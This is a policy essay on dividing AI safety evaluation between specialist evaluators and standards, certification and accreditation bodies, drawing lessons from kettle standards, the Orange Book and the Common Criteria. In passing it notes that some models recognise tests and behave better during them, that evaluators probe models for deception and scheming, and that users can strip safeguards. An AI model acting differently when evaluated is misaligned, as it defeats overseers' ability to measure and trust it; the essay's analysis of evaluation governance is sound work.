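# Coordinating AI safety evaluation with existing standards and compliance bodies

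## What evaluators, standards bodies and auditors each do

AI safety evaluators test AI models for dangerous capabilities, harmful behaviour and weak safeguards. They might check whether a model can help a novice make a pathogen, or whether a user's prompts can bypass its refusal to help. They mostly test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. The people who write the tests work mainly at AI companies, government institutes founded in 2023 or later, and a few small specialist groups.

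Standards bodies, laboratories, certifiers and auditors were doing related work on other products long before AI evaluators existed. Standards bodies publish agreed requirements and test methods, and the others check products and companies against them. Governments and customers now want to rely on AI safety tests, so someone has to decide who should write the tests for advanced AI, who should run them, and who should check the testers. The older bodies could take over the work, or AI evaluators could keep it, either permanently or until their methods settle. The choice depends largely on how much duplicated effort a takeover would save and how much it would slow or weaken the tests.

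### Four jobs in the life of a kettle

Electric kettles show how the older system works. One job is writing the standards. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) does this internationally for electrical goods, and one of its standards covers appliances that heat liquids. The 2024 edition of that standard added requirements for the strength of kettle handles, set pass criteria for impact tests on glass kettles and changed the liquid for the kettle spillage test to a salt solution (IEC, 2024).

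A testing laboratory takes a sample kettle, spills it, strikes it and records what happens. According to *Testing laboratories*, a page from IECEE, the IEC's certification system for electrical equipment, these "type tests" cover the whole standard and usually destroy the sample. The manufacturer runs lighter checks on every unit, and inspectors take random samples from the market.

The laboratory's report then goes to a certifier, who decides whether the kettle meets the standard and, if it does, issues a certificate. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines certification in *Conformity assessment* as written assurance from an independent body that a product, process, service or system meets specific requirements. ISO writes standards alongside the IEC but does not issue certificates. IECEE says third-party certification is more expensive than a manufacturer's own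 declaration, and that companies use it where a large market makes it worth the expense or a law requires it.

The remaining job is accreditation, in which an accreditation body examines laboratories and certifiers for competence and impartiality. The accreditation body must itself meet a standard, ISO/IEC 17011, as Larrimer explains on a trade site for auditors. Accreditation is usually optional for certifiers, according to ISO's *How to become a certification body*.

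These arrangements create mutual trust. IEC's *Assessing conformity* describes how, under the IEC's system, a product tested by a laboratory in one member country need not be retested in another, provided the laboratory has allowed for national differences. AI developers who face overlapping demands from several governments would like something similar.

### Who does these jobs for AI

ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, a committee that ISO and the IEC run jointly, develops international AI standards. It held its first meeting in April 2018, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), and its work ranges from terminology and data quality to the testing of AI systems. By spring 2026, iTeh's catalogue page *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42* listed 45 published standards.

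CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 is the European counterpart, a joint committee of two European standards organisations. It writes standards to support the EU's AI Act, and has missed its deadlines. These standards matter more than most because once the EU cites one in its Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the law.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the US government's measurement agency. It publishes voluntary guidance, such as its AI Risk Management Framework, and houses a centre that tests frontier models.

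Certification and accounting firms sell audits. BSI, a British company, is both the UK's national standards body and a commercial certifier. In July 2025 BSI (2025) warned of a "wild west" of unchecked AI auditors, with hundreds of UK firms offering AI assurance, many of them also AI developers. It also expected the Big Four accounting firms to launch AI audit programmes. BSI has a commercial interest in the warning about unchecked auditors because it sells accredited certification, but its concern about AI developers offering assurance seems fair. By March 2026 BSI (2026) was accredited by American, British and Dutch bodies (ANAB, UKAS and RvA) to certify how companies manage AI.

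AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced models. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and several institutes have since changed their names. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, a policy brief from the think tank IAPS, describes the early British, American and Japanese institutes as technical bodies that focus on evaluations and have no regulatory powers. It also reports critics' complaints that the institutes may duplicate the work of existing standards bodies and that their closeness to industry may make them less impartial.

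Specialist evaluators are non-government groups that mainly test models for safety. METR, in Berkeley, is best known for measuring the length of tasks that AI agents can finish by themselves. Apollo Research, in London, tests whether models deceive or scheme against their developers.

The jobs line up quite differently depending on what someone wants checked.

| Job | A kettle's safety | A company's management of AI | A frontier model's dangerous capabilities |
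|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the standard | IEC committee | SC 42 | Developers, institutes and specialist evaluators, each with their own methods |
| Testing or auditing | Testing laboratory | Certification firm | Mostly the same groups |
| Certifying | National certification body | Certification firm | No established certificate; evaluators report their findings |
| Accrediting | Accreditation body | ANAB, UKAS, RvA and others | No settled arrangement |

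In the right-hand column, one team often designs a test, runs it and interprets the score. This is natural in a young field, where the people who wrote a test usually understand it best, but it leaves outsiders with little basis for judging the result except the team's reputation.

### How a committee writes a standard

ISO and the IEC share a rulebook for making standards, and ISO/IEC (2026) is the current edition. National bodies, one per country, cast the votes. Those that have signed up to work on a committee's projects are called its "participating members".

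| Stage | What happens | Time | What it takes to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary (optional) | The committee studies a subject that may be too immature for a project | Up to 24 months, then automatic cancellation | A committee decision |
| Proposal | Members vote on whether to begin | 12 weeks, or 8 if hurried | Two-thirds of participating members voting, with at least four or five nominating experts |
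| Preparatory | A working group of experts writes a draft | No set length | Agreement on the draft |
| Committee | National bodies comment, in as many rounds as needed | 8 to 16 weeks a round | Consensus, as the chair judges it |
| Enquiry | All national bodies vote and comment | 12 weeks | Two-thirds of participating members' votes, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
| Approval | National bodies vote on the final text | 6 weeks | The same two thresholds |
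| Publication | Staff correct errors and publish | Up to 6 weeks | No further vote |

Consensus here means general agreement without sustained opposition from any important part of the interests concerned. Opponents have a right to be heard and to appeal, but they have no veto. The committee's leadership decides whether their opposition counts as sustained. A chair may skip the committee stage when the experts already agree. A draft that passes the enquiry vote without technical changes goes straight to publication.

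If every stage runs once at its default length, the periods for voting and comment alone add up to 38 weeks. An older ISO planning chart lists tracks of 18, 24 and 36 months, which start when members approve the proposal. On the two longer tracks, roughly the last year is spent preparing, translating, voting on, correcting and publishing a text that the committee has already drafted, so faster drafting saves only a limited amount of time. Under the rulebook, the chief executive's office cancels any project that has not reached the approval stage within 36 months, with a single extension of up to 12 months. Time that laboratories spend comparing their results from trials of a test method does not count toward the limit.

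SC 42's record fits the slow end of that range. The committee approved the project for ISO/IEC 42001, its standard on managing AI, in October 2020, and ISO published it 38 months later, in December 2023. OpenAI released GPT-3 a few months before the work began and GPT-4 before it ended. A companion standard for the firms that certify companies to ISO/IEC 42001 took about 33 months, from the committee's agreement to hold a ballot in autumn 2022 to publication in July 2025.

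A standard can change after publication. ISO/IEC require a review of a first edition within five years, and a committee can start a revision sooner, though a revision counts as a new project. The pace of revision and adoption is fine for kettles. Their standard had a sixth edition in 2012 and amendments in 2016 and 2018, and IEC (2018) advised countries to adopt the amended text 12 to 36 months after publication, so that testing laboratories had time to equip themselves.

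### How evaluators write a test

Safety evaluations follow fairly similar steps from group to group, though no single procedure governs them. Evaluators begin with a harm, such as an attack on a company's network, and ask what a model would need to be able to do to cause it. They turn the answer into tasks, such as breaking into a dummy server. *Towards AI Safety* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, 2024) defines a test case by its inputs, procedure and expected outcome. For a capability test, specifying the expected outcome means defining what counts as success, which can be hard when the task is open-ended.

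Evaluators try to get the model's best performance. They give it tools, vary the instructions and often ask the developer to switch off its safeguards, because a weak attempt would make the model look safer than it is. They repeat each task, since the model may succeed once and fail the next time, and they may compare the results with those of human experts. Someone must then judge how much danger a given score implies. A kettle's handle can be passed or failed against a set requirement, but for many AI capabilities nobody has agreed where the line should be.

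Evaluators also have to decide exactly what they are testing. Xia and colleagues separate the model from the system around it, which includes the tools it can use and the guardrails that limit it. This distinction undermines the assumption behind a type test, that one kettle represents every kettle of the same design. BSI describes the IEC's certificate scheme for electrical goods as a simple type test with no continuing requirements. Every copy of an AI model may be identical, but a copy with a web browser and a week to work can do things that a copy confined to a chat window cannot, so a result from one setting may not apply in another.

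A new model can make a good test useless. If the model solves every task, the test can no longer show the limits of its abilities or distinguish it from a stronger successor. If the tasks have become public, they may have entered the training data, and a high score may reflect memorised answers. A model that works for longer or uses new tools may open a route to harm that no existing task covers, and some models can recognise a test and behave better during it. *AI Safety Institutes*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site from around 2024, said that evaluations and safeguards that work on current models may fail on the next generation.

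A committee that needs three years to agree on a set of tasks would therefore probably publish one that was already too easy for the newest models. Other parts of an evaluation could last for years, such as definitions of terms, rules for reporting how many times a task ran and with what tools, and requirements for keeping test material secure. These also look much more like a standards committee's usual work.

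### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

Certifiers already sell certification to ISO/IEC 42001, a management-system standard for AI. The certificate is not a safety test result, though it is easily mistaken for one. An organisation that adopts the standard sets policies and objectives for developing or using AI, establishes processes to meet them, checks how those processes are working and improves them. ISO (2023) describes the standard as a way of managing AI risks across an organisation "rather than looking at the details of specific AI applications".

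When a developer seeks certification before releasing a model, the auditor may ask whether the company assesses the model's risks, who approves the release and whether records exist. An evaluator tests the model itself, for example by trying to make it plan a cyberattack. A company could follow an orderly process and still release a dangerous model, perhaps because the process relied on a weak test, or it could release a harmless model with hardly any paperwork. The audit still has some value, since a good test does little if nobody at the company is obliged to act on the result.

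Marketing can overstate what certification shows. BSI's 2026 announcement linked accredited certification to showing that a company's AI systems "are developed, deployed, and managed ethically", but an audit of management processes cannot establish this about any particular model.

The accreditation behind the certificates has the same limits. ANAB, the American accreditation body, opened its programme for ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers in January 2024, according to ANSI's *ISO/IEC 42001 AI Management Systems*. The specific rules for those certifiers, ISO/IEC 42006, came out 18 months later. Until then, certifiers used a general standard for auditors of management systems. ISO (2025) describes ISO/IEC 42006 as a supplement to that standard and says certifiers can also build it into wider schemes for AI products. Certifiers could therefore extend their work from auditing companies to certifying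 products, but someone would still have to supply the product tests.

### Merger, separate track or staged transfer

Under a merger, evaluation work would follow the existing bodies' procedures. SC 42 or JTC 21 would write the test methods, accredited laboratories would run them, and certifiers would issue certificates that other countries might accept. Developers would deal with one system. The committees would set its pace, and national bodies would have to agree on its terms.

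If AI safety evaluation stays separate from existing standards and compliance bodies, AI safety institutes, specialist evaluators and similar groups do the work using their own methods and timetables. They can replace a test as soon as a model becomes too capable for it. They can also contradict one another, and a developer may have to answer much the same question several times in different formats.

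The compromise is staged transfer, which means developing methods on a separate track and handing the mature ones to standards bodies. ISO/IEC already have procedures that would suit it. A committee may publish a Technical Specification while a subject is still developing, with an eight-week vote on the draft and no full enquiry stage. Where the market need is urgent, it may also adopt an outside organisation's published document as a Publicly Available Specification. That takes an eight-week vote and a simple majority, and within six years the document must either become another type of publication or lapse. The rules permit competing specifications in both cases. An evaluator's method could therefore enter the standards system without a three-year project if people can agree on when it is mature, which will be hard for tests that may stop working with each new model.

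Small groups find it harder to take part in standards work. ISO's list of outside organisations in formal liaison with SC 42 includes MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, but not METR or Apollo Research. Liaison organisations can comment and send experts but cannot vote. ISO/IEC reserve liaison at committee level for non-profit organisations with a broad international membership, so an evaluator without members would need a national body to nominate its staff as experts.

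None of the three arrangements has to cover all four jobs. SC 42 could standardise terms and reporting while the institutes kept writing the tasks. An accreditation body could assess specialist evaluators for competence and independence without any committee changing their methods. An accounting firm could check whether a developer had followed its own safety policy and rely on METR for the technical results. Some combinations are not possible, at least for now. *AI Safety Institutes* points out that certain national security tests may be open only to government bodies cleared to handle sensitive information. A committee could still agree on how a government should report that it had run such a test, but no commercial laboratory could take over running it.

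## The arguments for merging the work and for keeping it separate

Most people who have written about this question want standards bodies to handle part of safety evaluation and newer groups to handle the rest, but they disagree about where to divide it. Few want a complete merger or a complete separation. Some of the arguments on each side are weaker than they first appear, and at least one supports both sides.

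### Arguments for using the existing bodies

Cihon's *Standards for AI Governance* (2019) made the fullest early case for working through international standards bodies. He worried that countries and companies competing to build AI would neglect safety. Standards bodies already know how to bring experts to agreement and spread the resulting standards worldwide, so he thought a new institution might not be needed.

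Cihon's argument depends on why companies follow standards. Phone makers adopt a common protocol without enforcement because a phone that cannot call other phones is almost useless. Cihon calls this a network standard. A pollution limit has to be enforced, since each factory would save money by ignoring it. AI safety tests are mostly like the pollution limit, because a developer that finds a dangerous capability may have to delay a release, while much of the benefit goes to other people. Safety standards therefore need enforcement, and ISO and the IEC have more ways of getting it than a new organization would, through laws that cite their standards, government purchasing rules and large customers. If both claims are right, AI safety standards should end up with ISO and the IEC.

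Cihon's best evidence is ISO 14001, which covers how a company manages its environmental effects, much as ISO/IEC 42001 covers how it manages AI. By 2017, companies in 171 countries held more than 360,000 ISO 14001 certificates, even though certification could cost more than $100,000 per facility. This shows that companies will pay for certificates of good management, but it is much weaker evidence that they would accept a test that might stop them from selling a product.

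Merging the work could also help tests gain international recognition. A World Trade Organization agreement requires member states to use international standards where effective and appropriate ones exist, so an ISO/IEC test might displace conflicting national ones. But Cihon notes that the agreement covers only products and closely related processes, that scholars disagree about whether it applies to purely digital goods, and that governments may depart from a standard when urgent problems of safety or national security arise. Dangerous-capability tests address those same problems, so trade law seems a poor way to make governments accept one another's results. They would probably need a specific agreement, like the one that spares kettle makers from repeated testing.

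Merging the work could reduce repetition. If five authorities ask the same question about a model, one agreed test could answer all of them. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) gives a general version of this argument, drawn from the history of treaties and international organisations. Separate bodies each have to hire scarce machine-learning specialists, and small countries and civil society groups cannot afford to attend every meeting. Separate bodies can also contradict one another. For example, the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged industry to switch to hydrofluorocarbons, potent greenhouse gases that later became a problem for climate policy.

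Some of the saving is possible without merging the work. In *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (GPAI stands for general-purpose AI), Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) point to shared software such as METR's Task Standard, a common format for test tasks, and Inspect, a testing tool from the UK's AI safety institute. Tools like these make it cheaper for a second organisation to repeat a test, but a regulator can still refuse to accept the first organisation's result.

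O'Keefe, Leung and Anderljung describe how safety measures usually become law in the United States in *How technical safety standards could promote TAI safety*, a forum post about transformative AI (TAI) written when the EU's AI Act was still a proposal. Industry experts informally converge on good practice, private standards bodies turn some of it into standards, and lawmakers then refer to those standards in legislation. International bodies try to harmonise the results. Lawmakers will probably use whatever standards exist when they write future AI laws, so a good test that never became a standard could be left out.

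This is a strong reason to write safety standards, but it does not show that ISO or the IEC should write them. O'Keefe and colleagues suspect that existing bodies will not deal adequately with the most serious risks by default. They suggest looking into creating a new body. It could seek accreditation from ANSI, the organisation that coordinates American standards, and then use the same path into law. The US government can also write its own standards.

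They also value how standards are made. Open participation, a balance of interests and a right of appeal give lawmakers some reason to think a standard reflects more than one company's preferences. An outsider who dislikes a specialist evaluator's test has no comparable right to object.

In practice the procedure favours people with time. For *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, a June 2025 Oxford paper, Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts on AI standards. One contrasted people whom large technology companies pay to spend 80 hours a week on standards with civil society representatives who struggle to find five hours. Others described companies placing staff on several national committees, which matters when each country has one vote. OpenAI and several other developers of advanced AI were largely absent. These are impressions, and little public data exists to check them, but they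 fit the incentives Cihon described. An AI company can build its product without an international safety standard, so it has little reason to learn how the committees work.

### Arguments for a separate track

The most common objection to a merger is that standards bodies move too slowly. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, notes that capabilities change significantly every few months and researchers keep finding new ways to attack AI systems, so evaluation has to change with them. ISO's usual procedures could not keep up, and Roberts and Ziosi think even its fast-track procedures are too slow. They also worry that the lighter scrutiny in fast-tracking would make it easier for a company to get its own preferences adopted.

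Cihon took a more favourable view of the pace of standard-setting in a second 2019 piece, *AI & Global Governance*, whose subtitle called international standards an "agile tool". That description is reasonable when standards are compared with treaties or legislation, and O'Keefe and colleagues also say that standards can change faster than regulations. Standards look less agile when compared with an evaluator who can replace a test without a vote.

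A better reply is that a fast standard is useless if nobody trusts it. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) argues that faster work also has to be transparent, repeatedly validated, and adopted by regulators and markets. It suggests developing standards openly, in many versions, and asking a consensus body to ratify the result. It cites the internet as a model, where the flexible TCP/IP protocols beat the more rigid OSI. Roberts and Ziosi object that companies had to agree on internet protocols for their products to connect, but they gain no such benefit from agreeing on safety tests. A quick, informal group might therefore produce a good test that developers ignore.

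Expertise is also scarce. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) estimates that specialist non-profits and government-backed institutes together probably have only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees thought a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable in standards work. An evaluator who spends a day a week in committee has a fifth less time for testing, and the loss would be noticeable in such a small field. In a reply to O'Keefe and colleagues' post, Cihon suggested that AI companies employ dedicated staff to follow the committees and consult researchers only when a draft needs them. Scarcity can also support a merger, since five separate evaluation programmes need five sets of experts. Merging uses less of the experts' time only if it saves more testing than it adds in committee work.

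The need for secrecy limits what a committee could do with some tests. Leaked questions can end up in training data, and a detailed test of whether a model can help make a weapon might help an attacker. SC 42 had 45 participating and 25 observing countries when Roberts and Ziosi wrote, and a committee of that size cannot circulate a sensitive test and keep it secret. This argument applies only to the contents of certain tests, and perhaps some of the results, not to the rules for running and reporting them.

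The remaining worry is that participants will agree only on what they all already do. Cihon and colleagues describe a trade-off in treaties between wide participation and demanding commitments. Negotiators of the Paris climate agreement, for example, limited its legal obligations so that the United States could join without a Senate vote. In a standards committee, companies with weak testing have a reason to resist strong requirements. With a central body, lobbyists also have only one organization to influence. Keeping several bodies may not prevent this, since the richest companies can afford to send people to all of them.

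Cihon partly accepted this worry in his reply to O'Keefe and colleagues. He wrote that standards have difficulty influencing the leaders in a field and are most useful for spreading the leaders' practices to everyone else. A minimum standard for everyone else would be worth having because, as Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary*, one company can publish a model's weights with minimal evaluation even if another company would consider that model too dangerous to release openly. But frontier models come from the leaders, so a standard that mainly affects the other companies would miss many of the models that most need testing. It could even do harm if a law treated the minimum as sufficient.

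### How the proposals would divide the work

In addition to direct work in committees, Cihon's 2019 report suggested a version of staged transfer, in which companies or consortia develop benchmarks and procedures themselves and transfer them to ISO later. Bell Laboratories developed the C programming language before ISO adopted it, and Adobe did the same with PDF. More than a hundred standards had gone through the Publicly Available Specification route by then. Cihon thought early work on enforcing safety procedures might also go better outside SC 42.

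Stability helps in all his examples. A file format becomes more useful the longer it stays the same, because more people and programs can read it, whereas a capability test becomes less useful as models improve. The examples show that the handover procedure works, but they provide little evidence about whether a test would stay useful long enough for a handover to be worthwhile.

O'Keefe and colleagues imagined a new body that would concentrate on the most serious AI risks, publish its standards free of charge, and start or update them very quickly. It would state how much each standard reduces the worst risks, and it would not let developers infer from a completed checklist that a system is safe. The group expected that improving the existing bodies or creating new ones would take several years. Cihon replied that a dedicated body could well make sense. He also proposed a recurring survey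 in which experts rate how mature each safety practice is. This would provide a way to decide when a method is ready, which staged transfer badly needs. Another commenter warned against hastily standardising an approach that is later superseded by another.

In *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024), Kristina Fort asked which countries should be involved and compared three groupings in which AI safety institutes could help write standards.

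| | Seoul Declaration signatories | United States and China, perhaps with other signatories | All members of SC 42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | High | Medium | Low |
| Legitimacy | Low | Medium | High |
| Expertise | High | High | Low |
| Example of a suitable standard | Safety thresholds for frontier models | Plans for responding to incidents | Shared methods for interpretability |

The Seoul signatories are the ten countries and the EU that made a joint declaration on AI at a 2024 summit. Fort expects a small, like-minded group to move faster, and says it could later submit its standards to SC 42. But China and other excluded countries might reject those standards, and most of the institutes would need wider mandates and more staff. In the SC 42 model, the institutes would mainly advise their national standards bodies.

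The ratings are Fort's judgements, and some of the examples are debatable. Fort suggests interpretability, the study of how models work internally, as a subject for the slowest and least expert group, yet she also cites NIST's view that it needs more basic research before anyone standardises it. Still, it seems right that, in general, tests that need frequent revision suit a small expert group and shared vocabulary suits a large one. IAPS's *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* suggests a mixture in which core members would make the decisions, associates would contribute through working groups, and observers could take part in particular projects.

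Paskov and colleagues proposed a taskforce of independent researchers to write standards for evaluating general-purpose models in the EU, which they described as the only jurisdiction then able to mandate such evaluations. They would put it inside the institutions created by the AI Act rather than in CEN-CENELEC or ISO, mainly because the Act's institutions have legal powers and ties to developers. The taskforce could belong to the Act's scientific panel, whose members must be independent of industry, or to its advisory forum, which is open to industry and gives CEN a permanent seat.

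| Quality | Meaning | A problem it addresses | A rule that might help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal validity | The result is true of the test as run, rather than a product of faulty method | Rewording the questions changes the score | Specify sample sizes and statistical tests |
| External validity | The result is a good guide to behaviour outside the test | Meta tested whether Llama 3 complied with harmful requests, but users can cheaply remove its safeguards | Make a strong attempt to bring out the model's abilities, with advice from experts on the harm |
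| Reproducibility | The same data, code and conditions give consistent results | Another team cannot check a finding | Share code, data and settings securely |
| Portability | Different organisations can easily run the test on their own systems | Each evaluator has to rebuild it | Use software that works with any model |

Paskov and colleagues make the taskforce responsible for all four qualities, but a standards committee could take on much of the work on internal validity and reproducibility. For example, it could set rules for sample sizes and record-keeping without prescribing the tests themselves.

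The taskforce would update its standards about once a year, or sooner after a credible warning. It would also approve outside evaluators and audit their methods. Paskov and colleagues acknowledge several ways it could fail. It might not match industry salaries, and its rules on consensus and conflicts of interest might slow it down. Extra procedures could discourage new evaluators, and the existence of standards could make people think the risks were under control. They also list four assumptions behind the proposal, one of which is that its benefits exceed its costs. They estimate neither, and this is the assumption a sceptic would dispute.

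Roberts and Ziosi would divide the work by how settled each issue is. They call an issue "leading-edge" if it involves new risks or technical methods and "trailing-edge" if it is well established. Standards bodies would write general rules and management procedures for trailing-edge issues. AI safety institutes and industry consortia would write the detailed specifications, such as which tests to run. For instance, a standard might require a developer to evaluate a model, and a benchmark from MLCommons might supply part of the evaluation.

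Roberts and Ziosi considered two alternatives to the division of work they prefer. Newer groups could replace the standards bodies, but companies have weak incentives to write strong safety standards without outside pressure, and the older bodies already have certification systems and governments' trust. Or the standards bodies could speed up, but this might weaken the consensus procedures that make their work credible, and they would still be slower than an institute or consortium. Under the preferred division, detailed tests might never move to a standards body, so the arrangement is more permanent than staged transfer. It also requires standards bodies and AI safety institutes to cooperate closely, and Roberts and Ziosi found the links between them weak.

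They studied fairness in language models, which differs from dangerous-capability testing because countries disagree about values as well as methods. One participant said that a standard based on an American rule of thumb for detecting discrimination would be illegal to use in the UK. Governments have less reason to disagree about whether a model broke into a test server, so consensus might be easier there, though the problem of speed would remain.

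### An illustration with nine models

Suppose, using invented figures, that a committee takes 36 months to write a standard test and a new frontier model appears every 4 months, so nine models arrive before the standard is ready. Each model currently goes through five overlapping $500,000 assessments, which a merger would replace with one. Until the committee finishes, that one assessment would use older, weaker tests.

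The merger saves four assessments, or $2 million, per model. That is $18 million over the three years for nine models, but each gets a weaker test. The merger is worthwhile only if the weaker test adds less than $2 million of expected harm per model. That is easy to believe for minor harms. But for a disaster that would cost $10 billion, raising the probability by 0.02 percentage points per model would cancel the saving.

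The figure of nine releases does not by itself make the delay a decisive argument against merger, because each release adds savings as well as another weak test. More frequent releases weaken the case for merger only if they make the tests go out of date faster.

If the five assessments continue until the standard is ready, no model gets a weaker test in the meantime, and the main drawback of the committee is the time its members spend on it. If 20 experts each spend a tenth of their time on it for three years, that is six person-years of work. If the standard then works for only one year, it covers three models and saves 12 assessments, so it saves time overall only if an assessment takes more than half a person-year. If it works for five years, it covers 15 models and saves 60 assessments, and the threshold falls to about five weeks of one person's time.

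The overlap between the assessments matters just as much. If only one of the five repeats another, the merger can save $500,000 per model without losing distinct work, and raising the chance of the $10 billion disaster by 0.005 percentage points would cancel that saving. Even repeated assessments may be useful. Suppose each has an independent 50% chance of detecting a dangerous capability. Five of them would detect it about 97% of the time, compared with 50% for one. If all five teams use the same tasks and make the same mistakes, the other four add very little and the case for merging them is much stronger.

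The case for keeping the work separate also depends on the assessments influencing decisions. If a developer would release the model regardless of the results, a weaker test does little additional harm, and merging the work at least saves money.

Reasoning alone cannot establish how large the delay, duplication and weakening are. The relevant delay is the extra time a committee takes compared with evaluators trying to agree on something equally good by themselves. A committee's planned timetable is a poor guide to that delay, since Europe's committee has already missed its deadlines. Measuring duplication means comparing what the various documents and assessments require. Companies' complaints about overlapping state rules are not enough, because companies benefit from having fewer rules whether or not the rules overlap. Weakening is probably the hardest to measure, because it means comparing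 the standard a committee published with the tests evaluators would have used without it.

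## What happened when other industries put testing under standards bodies

Older industries already test products under shared standards, and their records give some indication of how much merging AI safety evaluation with existing standards bodies might delay, duplicate or weaken it. Computer security is the closest match, because its evaluators also examine software that attackers probe and developers keep changing. Cryptography adds evidence about queues, breast implants about fraud, and steam boilers about accidents.

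### The Orange Book

When people began sharing computers in the 1960s, US defence agencies worried that users without clearance could read secrets stored on the machines. The Department of Defense first paid contractors to build secure systems. In the late 1970s it decided instead to publish security criteria and evaluate commercial products against them. It opened an evaluation centre inside the National Security Agency (NSA) in 1981 and published the criteria, nicknamed the Orange Book, in August 1983. Lipner (2015), who reviewed the criteria before publication and later led secure software development at Microsoft, tells this history in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*.

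The criteria sorted products into classes. The counts below include repeat evaluations of new versions.

| Class | What it added | Evaluations, 1984–1998 |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Users decide who can open their files | 1 |
| C2 | Finer control over access, with a log of who did what | 32 |
| B1 | The system itself enforces secrecy labels such as "Top Secret" | 28 |
| B2, B3 and A1 | Increasingly rigorous design, ending with formal verification | 15 |

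The centre expected companies to start at C2 and move quickly to higher ratings, but by 1990 only two general-purpose operating systems had reached B2 or above. Commercial customers did not need secrecy labels, and even the government bought few of the most secure systems. In a Navy experiment, an email system built on the underlying security model was almost unusable.

In 1987 the government told agencies handling national security information to use C2 systems, under the slogan "C2 by '92". The centre finished 17 evaluations in 1994, having never before finished more than six in a year. The government could evidently use its purchasing power to get companies to take a test, but the test they took in large numbers was one of the easier ones, which most of them could pass with their standard products.

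Most of the people who applied the criteria had not written them, and this caused trouble from the start. An early draft had named RACF, an IBM security product, as likely to earn a C2 rating. Evaluators gave it the lower C1 rating in 1984, apparently because it did not stop new files from containing remnants of deleted ones. Evaluators and companies argued about what the criteria meant in an online forum that collected more than 2,500 entries between 1985 and 2000. Evaluators also began to demand detailed design documents for the lower classes, so companies hired people to write documents that their own engineers did not use. AI evaluators who hand their tests to accredited laboratories can expect similar arguments, particularly over open-ended tasks.

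### The Common Criteria

The American centre accepted only American companies' products, and other countries set up their own schemes. A company that wanted to sell on both sides of the Atlantic had to have its product evaluated twice. At the end of the 1990s, the Common Criteria, an international standard that ISO and the IEC publish as ISO/IEC 15408, replaced both the Orange Book and its European rival. This is about as close as computer security has come to a full merger. A company writes down its product's security claims, an accredited commercial laboratory tests the product against them, and a national authority reviews the laboratory's work and issues a certificate.

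The merger did reduce duplication. *Information Assurance* (2006), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that 22 countries recognised one another's certificates at the lower four assurance levels. By 2023, 31 countries used the standard under the recognition arrangement, according to NIAP (2023), the partnership that runs the American scheme.

Certifying each product also took a long time. *How Do Organizations Seek Cyber Assurance?* (2022) gives an average of six months to a year. Patel (2026) says in *SoK*, a review of how these evaluations go wrong, that they routinely take months to years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Estimates differ partly because people start counting at different points. GAO found that companies counted from the day they decided to seek a certificate, while laboratories counted from the day they signed a contract. Companies spent about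 six months on average preparing documents before testing could begin.

A shortage of validators made matters worse. In the 2005 fiscal year, the American scheme lost about ten of the government validators who reviewed laboratories' work, and a replacement needed 12 to 24 months of training. Meanwhile, the number of products in evaluation had grown from about 20 in 2002 to 142 in February 2006. Hiring more commercial laboratories would not have solved this, because the same small group of validators had to review every result.

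Many products were out of date by the time buyers could get them. Of 18 federal agencies that had bought evaluated products, ten told GAO that the products on the approved list were not the current versions, and seven said the list lacked products they needed. In the survey behind *How Do Organizations Seek Cyber Assurance?*, 60.66% of participants agreed that evaluation took too long compared with the product's life cycle. One complained that a certified release was years old when the certificate arrived, and another complained that cloud software came out monthly. Companies could reduce the problem by starting an evaluation before release, as one that GAO visited had done.

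A certificate also goes out of date, because it applies to one version of the product in one configuration. When a security patch is released, as Patel describes it, customers can install the patch and leave the certified version behind, or keep the certified version with a known flaw. The scheme allows certificates to be extended to minor updates, but the procedure moves more slowly than attackers do. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) examined 25 such updates to products with known flaws. One update, issued three years after certification, fixed three flaws that had been public before the product received its certificate. An AI developer that needed fresh approval for every change to a model's safeguards would face much the same choice after someone published a new way around them.

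Companies have nevertheless kept seeking certificates. *Defining Security Requirements with the Common Criteria* (2022) counted 275 newly certified products in 2019 and 367 in 2020. These numbers reflect government purchasing rules more than security, because a company that wants to sell to US national security agencies often must have its products certified.

### Whether certified products were safer

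Some certified products have had serious security failures. *TPM-FAIL* (2019) reported a remote attack that could extract secret keys from a security chip certified as resistant to that kind of leak. Patel describes how researchers defeated a certified device for entering bank card PINs by cutting a small hole in its case and inserting a paperclip. These failures show that certification does not guarantee security, but not whether certified products are safer than they would have been without it.

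Janovsky and colleagues came closer to answering that question by using software to match 5,356 certificates with a US government database of security flaws. They found 362 certified products with at least one known flaw. Products with higher assurance levels had only slightly fewer flaws, but those flaws were less severe on average. The correlation between level and severity was −0.28, where −1 would mean severity always fell as the level rose.

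This is modest evidence in the scheme's favour. Careful companies may both seek higher levels and write better software, so the evaluation may not have caused the difference. The comparison covered only certified products, so it doesn't show how they compare with uncertified ones. It also excluded smartcards, whose makers seldom report flaws to the database.

Evaluations did find problems. Officials told GAO that an average evaluation led to two or three fixes, and six of the seven companies it visited said the process had improved how they developed products. Fifteen of the 18 agencies reported some benefit. But a company could also deal with a flawed feature by removing it from the evaluation. After several years and more than a hundred certified products, the American scheme could not show how well it worked, because it had never collected figures on the flaws its laboratories found. Confidentiality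 agreements between laboratories and companies made those figures hard to obtain.

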